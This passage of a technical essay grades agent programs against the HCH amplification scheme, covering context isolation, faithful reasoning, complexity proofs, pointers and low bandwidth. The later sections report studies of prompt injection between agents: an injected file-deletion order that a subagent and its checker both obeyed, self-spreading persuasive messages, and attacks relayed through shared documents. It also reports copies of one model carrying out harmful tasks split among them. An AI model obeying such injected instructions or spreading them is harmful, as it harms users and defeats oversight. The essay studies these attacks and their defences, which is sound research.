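- **Partly met:** children can make subcalls, but only under some settings or with fewer rights than their parents. This covers a recursive program that someone runs with its depth set to one, and a tree whose lower nodes can ask questions but can't run the code that the top node can. It also covers the Mosaic sessions with what Ought called oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information who answered some subquestions directly to save time.
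- **Not met:** no allowance, however large, would let a child make a subcall. Fixed pipelines, revision loops and single layers belong here, as do products that forbid a subagent to start subagents of its own.

A limit of twenty levels gets the same grade as a limit of two. Extra levels also add calls that can go wrong, and in recursive language models they have sometimes lowered the score.

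## Context isolation: what a subcall may see

In the equation HCH(q) = H(q, HCH), a node's reply depends only on its question and on the machine, which is the same everywhere in the tree. The parent's notes don't appear in the equation, so two parents who send the same question for different reasons must get the same answer or, if H's replies vary by chance, answers from the same distribution.

Computer security has a name for this property. Classical non-interference, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes it, concerns whether a change in a protected input can affect an output that someone observes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, adapt the idea to programs that call language models. Because a model's replies are partly random, they compare distributions of outputs instead of single outputs. For context isolation, the protected input is the parent's context and the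 output is the child's reply:

    P(r | m, c) = P(r | m, c′)

Here m is the message, r is any reply, and c and c′ are any two contexts the parent might have when it sends m. The message includes everything the child can reach by following pointers in it. It also includes the number of calls the child may make, since a child allowed more calls may answer differently. If the child remembers earlier exchanges, as in strong HCH, the notes it already holds must also be the same on both sides.

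Garby and colleagues prove a slightly weaker property than the equation above, because theirs lets the protected input affect whether the program finishes. The two properties are the same for programs that always finish. A budget makes every call in a tree finish, so the equation is the right standard here.

### Running the test

Suppose the mayor asking about the flood wall has said she wants to build it. The top node sends a child the question "What would a two-metre wall along the east bank cost?" A tester can send this exact question many times, with the mayor in favour of the wall in half the runs and against it in the rest. If the estimates are lower when she is in favour, something besides the message has reached the child.

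One run can't reveal a violation of context isolation. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about a similar requirement for security tests, where it takes a pair of runs to show a violation on a server without randomness. When replies vary by chance, the tester needs enough runs to tell two distributions apart. Testers can't prove isolation with any number of runs, because nobody can try every context, but they can prove it from the design if the child gets the same input and tools whatever is in the parent's notes.

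The test doesn't restrict what the parent writes. The mayor's wishes may lead the top node to ask about the cheapest wall instead of the safest, and the child's answer will then differ. HCH allows this, because deciding what to ask is H's job. Isolation only requires that anything the child gets from the parent's context comes through the message.

### Four ways to start a child

The ten-line `answer` program starts every child with a fresh context that contains only the subquestion. *LACUNA* (2026), which treats calls to agents as ordinary expressions in a program, gets a similar result from standard scoping rules. It puts the subagent inside its own function, where the subagent can see the function's argument and the program's top-level definitions but not the caller's local variables. In the experiments of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), each call to a specialist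 creates a new state whose only user message is the text that the orchestrator wrote. The framework enforces this instead of relying on an instruction that a model might ignore, so this arrangement passes the test, as does the one in *LACUNA*.

Products often add material besides the parent's message to a fresh context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also receives the project's instruction files and a snapshot of its code repository's state. Material that stays the same whatever the parent does can't pass information from the parent. But if the parent edits an instruction file and the child then reads it, the edit changes the child's input without changing the message.

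A forked copy starts with the parent's whole conversation. Garby and colleagues' language has a `fork` command for this, and a `clear` command that empties the conversation. One of their programs gives a model detailed instructions for extracting British postcodes, then forks once for each of three addresses. Every fork inherits the instructions, so its own message can be short, and no fork sees another's address. But a forked child in the flood-wall example would read what the mayor wants and could adjust its estimate to suit her, so forking alone fails the test. Putting `clear` at the start of the fork fixes this, because the child then begins with an empty conversation. The parent resumes with its conversation intact when the child finishes.

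A forked child also has the parent's reasoning in its own history, which may make that reasoning more persuasive. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the same argument was labeled as their own earlier reasoning.

Shared files can undo the isolation of a fresh context. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, require every prompt to a subagent to be self-contained, but by default subagents inherit their parent's workspace permissions. Suppose the top node has saved a draft in the workspace that recommends the wall. If a child lists the files and opens the draft, the lookup is deliberate, but nothing in the child's message pointed to the draft, so the arrangement fails. It would pass if the child could open only the files its message points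 to. A store that nobody can change during the run would also pass, since it works like a library.

Blocking access to particular files may not be enough if the child can search. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which excluded text cannot influence a decision. A search tool violates them if the excluded text changes which permitted records it selects. For example, an excluded draft might push an engineer's report off the first page of results even though the child can't open the draft.

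Ought had another reason to stop nodes from altering data that distant nodes use. Under this restriction, H's job is simply to return whatever most helps the agent that created her. If she could also affect other parts of the tree without going through her parent, it would be less clear what she should do. Some software lets the user choose whether to isolate subagents. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, has a setting for whether a subagent shares its parent's memory or gets a new one.

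A summary written by the parent passes the test, because the summary is the message. It can still contain the parent's preferred conclusion, which the parent may include inadvertently. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary outputs carried some information about a secret even when the model correctly refused to reveal it. A summary of the parent's conversation fails the test if the program, rather than the parent, attaches it to every question, because the child's input can then change while the parent's message stays the same.

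### Isolation is not independence

If a model gives the same wrong price for a certain kind of wall 90 per cent of the time, two copies that can't see each other's answers will both give that price 81 per cent of the time. The copies have the same weights, so their agreement is weak evidence that the price is right. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns, "Fresh is not the same as independent." *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) observed this effect when an orchestrator delegated its reading to a subagent. Whenever the subagent was the same strong model as the orchestrator, the error matched that of the model working alone.

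HCH requires the same H at every node, so all nodes share her blind spots, and their errors need not be independent. Using a different model for some nodes might make their errors less alike, which could matter for safety, but it would take the program further from HCH.

### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

The main argument for isolation is that a child can't tailor its answer to its parent's preferred conclusion if it doesn't know what that conclusion is. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted a model's written reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, a model picks an option because the user suggested it, then writes a justification that never mentions the suggestion.

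"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares three methods. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context. In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers each one in a separate context. For the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the model asks when each band was formed. With factored decomposition, the context in which it answers "1996" for The Shins contains no mention of Paramore. The model can then use the answers so far to revise its list of subquestions, repeating this until it has the information it needs. A final call takes the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and picks an option.

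The calls that write the subquestions and those that choose the final answer receive the original question, including anything misleading in it, so only the calls that answer subquestions are isolated.

The model in these experiments came from the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets: HotpotQA and StrategyQA, which need several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways:

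- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. The score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to reach the answer it finally gave.
- **Corruption.** They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model write the remaining steps again, and counted how often the final answer changed.
- **Misleading cues.** They measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer, or when the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A.

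| Measure (%, except the truncation score) | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

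The difference between the last two columns is the best guide to what separate contexts add, although the two methods also produce their subquestions differently. On corruption, writing subquestions in one context raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 points over chain of thought, and separating the contexts raised it by only another 4.9. On suggested answers, writing subquestions in one context made the model easier to mislead than chain of thought did, but separating the contexts cut the loss from 29.1 points to 9.2. This result bears most directly on isolation, because the suggestion was in the parent's context and didn't have to appear in any subquestion. Some of the remaining loss may come from the calls that did see it. The cue about option A had little effect on any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise.

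Separate contexts also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On OpenBookQA, the model scored 85.7 per cent with factored decomposition and 88.0 per cent when it saw worked examples and answered without written reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, received no useful answer, and repeated the subquestion.

Factored decomposition also made the model less biased towards users' opinions, but this probably doesn't support isolation. In the experiment, users described themselves and their opinions before asking a related question. A model that ignored the user's opinions would disagree with the user half the time. With factored decomposition the model disagreed 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought this was likely because the model had failed to write subquestions from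 which it could work out the user's views. If so, it was less biased because it had lost that information, and it might lose useful information in the same way.

### Evidence from newer models

These figures describe one model from 2023, and the truncation and corruption tests come from a companion study. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which presents both studies, reports that larger and more capable models reasoned less faithfully on most of the tasks. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

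The methods are still in use. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also corrupts individual steps to see whether they affect the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats a step as more unfaithful the more it draws on earlier text outside the steps meant to support it. An isolated child can't draw on its parent's earlier text unless the message contains it, so isolation removes this kind of unfaithfulness between nodes, though the child can still reason unfaithfully within its own context.

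Evidence that a fresh context improves a model's judgment is weaker than it first seemed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that the model found with the share of its reports that were correct:

| What the reviewer could see | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
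| Only the work, in a fresh session | 28.6 |
| The full history of the original session | 27.1 |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8 |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later excluded one set of reviews whose records could not be verified and compared the averages over several runs. Only the advantage over a repeated review in the original session remained significant. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, points out that the comparison with a single review in the original session changes both the context and whether the reviewer can see the request. Song's small study therefore doesn't establish that isolation by itself makes a reviewer better.

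Good subquestions matter more when the nodes are isolated, because a child can't check its question against the original. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps, But Helps Models Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 decompositions written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Of these, 103 were consistent with the original question and kept its structure. The other 17, about one in seven, would have given isolated children a faulty plan.

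### When the child needs what it can't see

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured what can go wrong when a parent delegates to its children. They gave four models tasks such as finding the release years of five books. In one setup, a single model did all the web searches. In the other, an orchestrator had to send each item to an executor, a copy of the same model that started with a fresh context and returned only its final answer.

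On facts from before the models' training data ended, the single model and delegation both averaged 77 per cent accuracy. On more recent facts, the single model scored 75 per cent and delegation 66 per cent. The worst case was GPT-5 on economic growth rates for 2025, where delegation lowered accuracy from 89 to 35 per cent.

One cause was that orchestrators added wrong assumptions to their messages. *The Calamity Club* is a book, but an orchestrator asked its executor for the release year of a film with that title. An executor that could see the other titles on the list might have noticed that they were all books. Executors also left information out of their replies. One couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling executors to report such failures helped only a little.

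Isolation is not the only cause of these losses. The orchestrators had no search tool, so they could not check anything themselves, whereas a parent in an HCH tree has the same rights as its children. But the film example does show a weakness of isolation, since the child has no way to tell that its parent has misunderstood the task. This is one reason engineers disagree about how much context a subagent should get.

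A more serious objection is that a child can't object to the purpose of its work if it can't see that purpose. For example, a child asked only to price a two-metre wall has no reason to mention that the wall would push floodwater into the next village. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on harmful tasks, letting each pass instructions to a copy of itself that saw only those instructions. Four of the models carried out more of the tasks in full than when they worked alone, and two carried out fewer.

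A defender of isolation can answer that the top node knows about the plan and should be the one to object. A child can also reply that it needs to know what the estimate is for before giving one. But both safeguards depend on careful nodes. If the top node splits the project into enough harmless-looking pieces without considering the whole, no node below it has enough context to notice the problem.

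### Does reflection give isolation up?

Ought worried about a similar failure, in which every H does her best with what she can see and no step looks wrong locally, yet the whole computation goes wrong. It suggested adding a command, "reflect", that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which H can create subagents to examine. If the data includes the nodes above her, she can also find out what her answer is for. For example, an H who doesn't know which unit to use for a length can look at the nodes above her instead of asking her parent.

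Whether this breaks isolation depends on which part of the tree the command shows. Isolation holds if a node sees only the work of its own descendants, because the test restricts only what reaches a child from its parent. If every node can read its ancestors, the program fails the test. The child who prices the wall could then use the command to learn that the mayor wants a low figure, even though its message is the same as before.

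A parent can still share its notes by putting a pointer to them in the message. Everything reachable through that pointer then counts as part of the message, so the test allows the child to read it, and anyone who inspects the message can see that the child had access. Different nodes could also have different access. An isolated child could price the wall without being influenced by the mayor's wishes, and after it has replied, another node could read the whole tree and check whether the project harms anyone, including people in the village.

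Ought was unsure how well reflection would work. The tree may be far too large for one person to read, so the nodes would have to divide the work of understanding it. If they could already do that reliably, they might not have made the original mistake.

### Declared and actual isolation

A designer may believe that nodes are isolated when they are not. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August report by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages. A grade for isolation should therefore depend on everything that a running node can read or change, including through its tools, and not only on the text in its prompt:

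- **Met:** each child starts with a fresh context, and the program prevents it from reading anything that its parent or other nodes can change, unless its message leads there. The `answer` program meets this, and a summary written by the parent is compatible with it.
- **Partly met:** each child starts with a fresh context but has another route to its parent's context that it may or may not use. Examples are a shared workspace, an instruction not to open certain files, and a reflect command that shows a node its ancestors.
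- **Not met:** the program gives every child its parent's context whatever the message contains, as when it forks the conversation, adds an automatic summary of it, or loads a shared memory into every prompt.

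## Messages between nodes: pointers and bandwidth

An isolated node learns about its task only from its message and anything the message points to, so a tree's abilities depend on whether messages can carry pointers as well as text. Bandwidth, the amount a node can read at once, may affect how easily an outsider can mislead the tree. A low-bandwidth tree also needs pointers, because a node that can read only a few words at a time needs a way to pass on what it hasn't read.

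### Sorting a million readings

Suppose the town's flood node has to rank every level the river has reached, and the gauge has recorded a million readings. In weak HCH, the question has to contain all of them as text. A person with 15 minutes can't read a million numbers, so, as Ought points out, the tree fails at its first node.

With pointers, the question can be "Sort [readings]". The node that receives this question can open the pointer, pass it on or leave it closed. Suppose the program stores the readings as a linked list, in which each part holds one item and a pointer to the rest. A node that opens [readings] then sees only "2.31, then [rest]".

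A standard method called merge sort needs three kinds of question:

    Split [list]         → two lists half as long, [A] and [B]
    Sort [list]          → split it, sort both halves, merge the results
    Merge [A] and [B]    → one sorted list

A merging node opens the front of each list. If the fronts are "1.90, then [C]" and "2.31, then [D]", 1.90 comes first. The node asks another node to merge [C] with [B], receives a pointer [E] to the result, and replies "1.90, then [E]" without looking inside [E]. No node has to compare more than two readings. Splitting a million readings into single items takes about 20 halvings, so the tree needs about 20 rounds of merging with up to a million calls in each, or about 20 million calls in total.

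Nodes can search a book in a similar way. Ought gives H the book as a linked list and shows her the first few sentences, but a tree can search faster than a reader who goes from front to back. Suppose the top node has to find out why the town council rejected a flood wall in 1953, and it has a pointer to a 512-page history of the town. It sends the question to two children and gives each a pointer to half the pages. The children divide their pages the same way, and nine levels below the top, 512 nodes each read one page and reply "nothing here" or send back a pointer to a passage. The search takes 1,023 nodes, and the top node opens only the passages the others found.

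This works well if one page gives the reason. But page 300 might record the vote while page 40 mentions that the mayor's brother owned the riverbank. The node reading page 40 has no indication that this is relevant, so it has no basis for reporting it. A node that has information about the vote can request a second search for the land's owner. Pointers make that search easy to start, but some node has to generate the question.

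### What it means to access a complexity class

Hubinger compared trees with and without pointers by asking which classes of problem each can solve. Complexity theory groups problems by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. EXP allows exponentially many steps, and R contains every problem that some algorithm always solves eventually. Each class contains the ones before it.

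In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, H is an algorithm that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. During training, H can get an answer from the model M in a single step. The paper assumes that training is perfect and that the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A model is optimal if it has the lowest possible training loss, which for imitative amplification means that M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q. A training proposal *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model solve that problem on every input.

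H doesn't have to be able to check the model's answers. She can trust them only if she already knows that the model is optimal. The results are also lower bounds, so a proposal that accesses PSPACE might access more.

### Weak HCH, first with PSPACE and then with EXP

In both proofs about weak HCH, H simulates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under its head determine what it writes, which way the head moves and what state comes next. The original question, p, is whether the machine accepts a certain input.

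For PSPACE, each message contains p, the machine's state and everything on the tape. H works out one step, asks the model about the resulting state and tape, and copies the reply. The chain ends when the machine stops. This strategy works only if the tape stays short enough for H to copy into each message.

A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill a tape that is far too long for any message. Hubinger later showed that weak HCH can handle such machines too, because nodes can ask about one cell at a time. The questions take two forms:

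- **p:i** asks for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after i steps.
- **p:i:j** asks for the symbol j cells to the right of the head after i steps, or to the left if j is negative.

To answer p:5, H asks three questions about the step before:

    p:5
    ├── p:4       state, and symbol under the head
    ├── p:4:−1    symbol one cell to the left
    └── p:4:1     symbol one cell to the right

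She learns from the first reply what the machine does next. If the head moves left or right, she gets the symbol it lands on from one of the other two replies.

To answer p:5:3, she first asks p:4 so that she can work out how the head moved. If it moved right, the cell that is now three places from the head was four places away before, so she asks p:4:4. If the cell is the one the machine has just written on, she can work out the symbol herself. For questions about step 0, she already knows how the machine started. To answer p itself, she calculates a number of steps within which the machine must stop, and asks for its state at that point.

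All of these questions are short because even a huge number takes few digits to write. A machine that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps needs values of i with at most 101 digits. The head moves at most one cell per step, so j never exceeds the number of steps.

The questions are short but numerous. If every question started a new call, the number of calls would at least roughly double with each step of the machine, and simulating 300 steps would take more calls than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these calls repeat the same question, so a program that stored its answers would need far fewer. The proof doesn't have to count the calls, because H gets each of the model's answers in one step.

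### How pointers lift the limit

The EXP strategy fails when the machine runs so long that H can't write down the step number i. If a machine needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, i has about 2ⁿ binary digits, which is again too long for a message.

In strong HCH, H stores the tape as two linked lists that start at the head, with [L] pointing to the cells on the left and [R] to the cells on the right. The message contains p, the state, the symbol under the head and these two pointers, so it needs neither the step number nor the full tape. To move right, a node adds the symbol it has just written to the front of [L], opens the front of [R] to find the next symbol, and asks another node to continue. The message stays the same length however long the tape grows, so this works for any machine that eventually stops. Imitative amplification with strong HCH therefore accesses R.

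| Scheme | What a message contains about the machine | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of H alone | There are no subcalls | P |
| Weak HCH, first proof | The state and the whole tape | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, second proof | A step number and sometimes a cell number | EXP |
| Strong HCH | The state, one symbol and two pointers | R |

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume optimal models of unlimited power, which nobody can build, and an H who can solve every problem in P. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that he can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P, but can solve small cases of problems that are probably outside P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and memory. The commenter also found these proofs less convincing than an earlier one about debate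 between AI systems, because he didn't expect any of the schemes to work by simulating Turing machines.

Optimality also rules out occasional mistakes. A node that makes one error per million calls would make about 20 errors in the 20 million calls that merge the river readings. One misplaced reading may do little harm in a sorted list, but one wrong symbol on a Turing machine's tape can reverse the final answer.

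The result for strong HCH also assumes that nobody can tamper with the pointers. Strong HCH forbids overwriting data, but in ordinary software a pointer is often the name of a file. If another agent edits that file, the next node continues from the altered tape and cannot detect the change, because its message is the same as before.

Hubinger thought the proofs could reasonably be read as something like analogies that help people see how powerful the proposals are in theory. The proofs show that message length is what limits these strategies without pointers, but they give no reason to expect that a particular language model will answer better once it has pointers.

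### High and low bandwidth

Nodes that can open pointers may still differ in how much they read at a time. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders noticed that Christiano's writing suggests two different pictures of H, whom Saunders calls the overseer.

A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, and may read as much of her question and the replies to her subcalls as she can in that time. The main requirement is that she tries to help. Ought's 15-minute workers fit this description. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only questions and subcall replies that belong to a fixed, finite set, and must pass on anything larger without looking at it.

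Christiano guessed at a safe size in *Universality and security amplification*. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not containing an attack, by which he means a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These numbers count queries that someone makes up at random, whereas Saunders reads them as sizes of the input set. The difference seems small, because Christiano also describes the restricted H as someone who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

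The lower figure comes from what people could test. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano suspected that with a little deliberate effort they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year of their work would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random queries, a range that includes 10⁸.

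Neither number allows H to read much. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴ choices for each word:

| What a node can see at once | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Two words | 10⁸ |
| Five words | 10²⁰ |
| Seven words | 10²⁸ |
| 100,000 words | 10⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |

Saunders therefore translates Christiano's range as two to seven arbitrary words. Ordinary English is more predictable, so he estimates that the same range covers 10 to 38 words of it. The buyer's follow-up about her contract, "From posting or from receipt?", has five words and falls where Christiano was unsure.

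The last row roughly describes a language model with a context of 100,000 tokens, if we count each token (a word or part of a word) as one word from the same vocabulary. Even at Saunders's rate for typical English, the number of possible inputs would have tens of thousands of digits. Testing could not cover a noticeable fraction of them.

The limit has to apply to everything a node can see at once. If H can open ten two-word messages one at a time and keep them all in her notes, she can see 20 words, which allows 10⁸⁰ possible inputs. The program for strong HCH keeps adding to a node's notes in this way, so short messages alone don't give it low bandwidth. Closed pointers add almost nothing to the count, because a node sees the same marker whatever is behind it.

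### Why reading less might be safer

The limit exists because one bad input could corrupt a whole tree. Suppose a page that the flood node consults contains a misleading argument that persuades H to sabotage the project. The node can include the argument in its reply to its parent, which can then pass it up to its own parent or down to any child it consults afterwards. Context isolation doesn't stop this, because the argument travels in the messages.

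More copies of H don't help if the same argument persuades all of them. By contrast, Christiano says, a large group can outvote random failures, such as a destructive urge that strikes a person one day in a million. He uses the term *security amplification* for the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

His plan is to make sure that no node ever has to read anything complicated enough to be an attack. He measures a query's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up by chance. If someone with no bad intentions makes up queries at random, and query Q appears with probability µ(Q), then:

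    k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity k_A, and nodes can keep splitting any query until its pieces have some lower complexity k₀. Every piece is then too simple to be an attack, so an attacker needs something more complex than k_A to corrupt the group. The group can then replace the individual in a larger group, and this can be repeated until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

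This depends on subqueries being simpler than the queries they come from, and closed pointers help make them simpler. "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" can both lead to "When did [a] happen?" Many queries produce this subquery, so it can be more likely than any one of them. Christiano assumes that half of all random queries are subqueries of other random queries. If each query has 16 subqueries, then a subquery is simpler than its parent as long as no possible parent has more than 1/32 of the total probability. In effect, each subquery must omit about five bits of information about its parent.

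Christiano didn't defend the details of his measure, writing, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". The plan also has a problem that low bandwidth doesn't solve. A node might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions are harmless to read, but together they can produce a system that pursues a mistaken idea of what the user wants, even without an attack.

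### The price of low bandwidth

If H can receive only a finite number of inputs, someone could in principle record her response to each one and replace her with a lookup table. This is practical for 10⁸ inputs, because 500 people each answering 200,000 queries a year, Christiano's rate, could write the table in a year. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

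Much of what people know doesn't fit in such a table. Christiano gives the example, which he credits to Wei Dai, of translating a French sentence. A good translator reads the whole sentence and produces an English one, often without being able to explain how. Under low bandwidth, no translator sees the whole sentence, so the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

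Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes the restricted H is still *universal*, meaning that enough copies of her could become arbitrarily smart in other ways and learn to use outside sources, such as human translators, safely. He also thinks explicit reasoning can replace more intuition than people expect. In a game he played three times, two debaters tried to convince a judge of what was in a picture. A debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that the left ear is two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. He believes the honest debater can win this quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps upwards from pixels to "cat". This is thin evidence, because an honest debater may use ordinary sight to decide which steps to present, while a tree has to find them without anyone seeing the whole picture.

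Saunders thinks that, at low bandwidth, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, and the AI learns from that. In his view, it is then no longer accurate to say that the AI learns to reason from humans. He became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood this. Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version more likely to work, but Saunders warned that readers tend to imagine a high-bandwidth tree, which feels familiar and could be built today, and then mistakenly count Christiano's confidence as support for it.

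People can make the same mistake when they compare language-model programs to HCH. The nodes in such a program can read long documents, and much of their skill depends on doing so. This makes them high-bandwidth, so they can't be trusted on the grounds that every message is too simple to be an attack.

### How harmful instructions spread between models

Christiano and Saunders were guessing about people, but researchers now have measurements for language models, mostly of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data and a model follows them as though its user had written them.

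A case in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) shows why extra copies may not help. A user asked for Python advice from a web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator sent one subagent to read the page and another instance of the same model to check its work. Both returned accurate summaries, but both also followed the instruction. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the deletion. This is only one run, but the checker failed the way Christiano expected copies to fail when they read the same attack.

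*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks that travelled in messages between agents succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 2.8 per cent when every message carried a signature and a record of its origin, and to 1.2 per cent with four defences together. These figures probably overstate the risk for a typical current system, because the models were released in 2024 and the paper reports the highest rate among three models for each attack. The effect of signatures is surprising, because a signature shows who sent a message and a corrupted agent can still sign its own. A filter that checked messages for instructions and limited their length left the rate at 31 per cent, though any limit that leaves room for ordinary reports is far above seven words.

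An attack is more dangerous if each victim infects others. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an evolutionary search to develop messages that would spread by persuasion. In one experiment, pairs of agents briefly exchanged messages, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. Agents infected by the researchers passed the message on in 61 per cent of meetings. Later agents did so in 55 per cent of meetings if they had copied it into their standing instructions, and in 17 per cent if they had saved it elsewhere. At 55 per cent, an infection tends to grow if each carrier meets two or more new agents. A node in a tree can easily consult that many, although most nodes don't have rewritable standing instructions.

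Papadopoulos and colleagues also report more reassuring results. Messages spread weakly in a coding team when they had to pass through an intermediary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages they tested, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, even when the researchers evolved new messages against it. A warning is much less limiting than restricting every node to a few words. However, people can rely on it only as far as they have tested it, and they can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs to a high-bandwidth node.

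According to *INFA-Guard* (2026), finding and repairing the original attackers may also come too late to stop a group of agents from failing, because the agents they infected keep passing the harm on.

### Long attacks through short messages

Some evidence supports the idea that short messages are safer. *Twin Agent* (2026) bases a defence on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long injections. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the messages that survived many meetings included an instruction for each agent to copy the full text word for word. When agents paraphrased the message, it often became milder. If a node reads only seven words at a time, that text is too short to contain a harmful instruction, a reason to obey it and directions for copying both.

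Limiting message length doesn't keep bandwidth low if a short message can lead to a long one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had no direct contact and only read documents that other assistants had helped to write. When an infected assistant had to reproduce the whole attack from memory, the text got worse at each step. In the main version, the assistant only had to remember the attacker's goal and an instruction to send its documents to an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full attack. With GPT-5.6 Luna in the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants, through chains of up to eight steps. The service's address worked much like a pointer, so a program with low bandwidth must limit what nodes can open as well as what they can send.

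Some current defences prevent a model from opening a pointer it holds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, the program stores it in a variable that the privileged model can use without seeing its contents. This is stricter than strong HCH, where a node may open any pointer it holds.

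*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) objects that a privileged model given only closed pointers can't reason about the content behind them, such as whether a message is urgent. A compromise is to let the model read replies of a restricted type. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values and a date within one century has about 36,500, both far below 10⁸. A false "yes" can still mislead the model, but it can't carry instructions.

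### Grading pointers and bandwidth

Pointers and low bandwidth need separate grades because a program can have either one without the other. The pointer grades apply only to strong HCH, because weak HCH forbids pointers. Neither version requires low bandwidth, so a high-bandwidth program can still have the structure of HCH. However, the argument that every input is too simple to be an attack doesn't apply to such a program.

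| Grade | Pointers | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Any node can open a pointer, pass it on or leave it closed, in questions and in replies, and nobody can change the data behind it | Everything a node can see at once comes from a set of at most about 10⁸ inputs |
| Partly met | The program has pointers but restricts which nodes may open or send them, or lets someone change the data behind them | The whole input has a limit between 10⁸ and 10³⁰, or only some parts have a small limit, such as yes-or-no replies |
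| Not met | Nodes can exchange data only by writing it out in full | A node can read long passages of free text in its question and in the replies |

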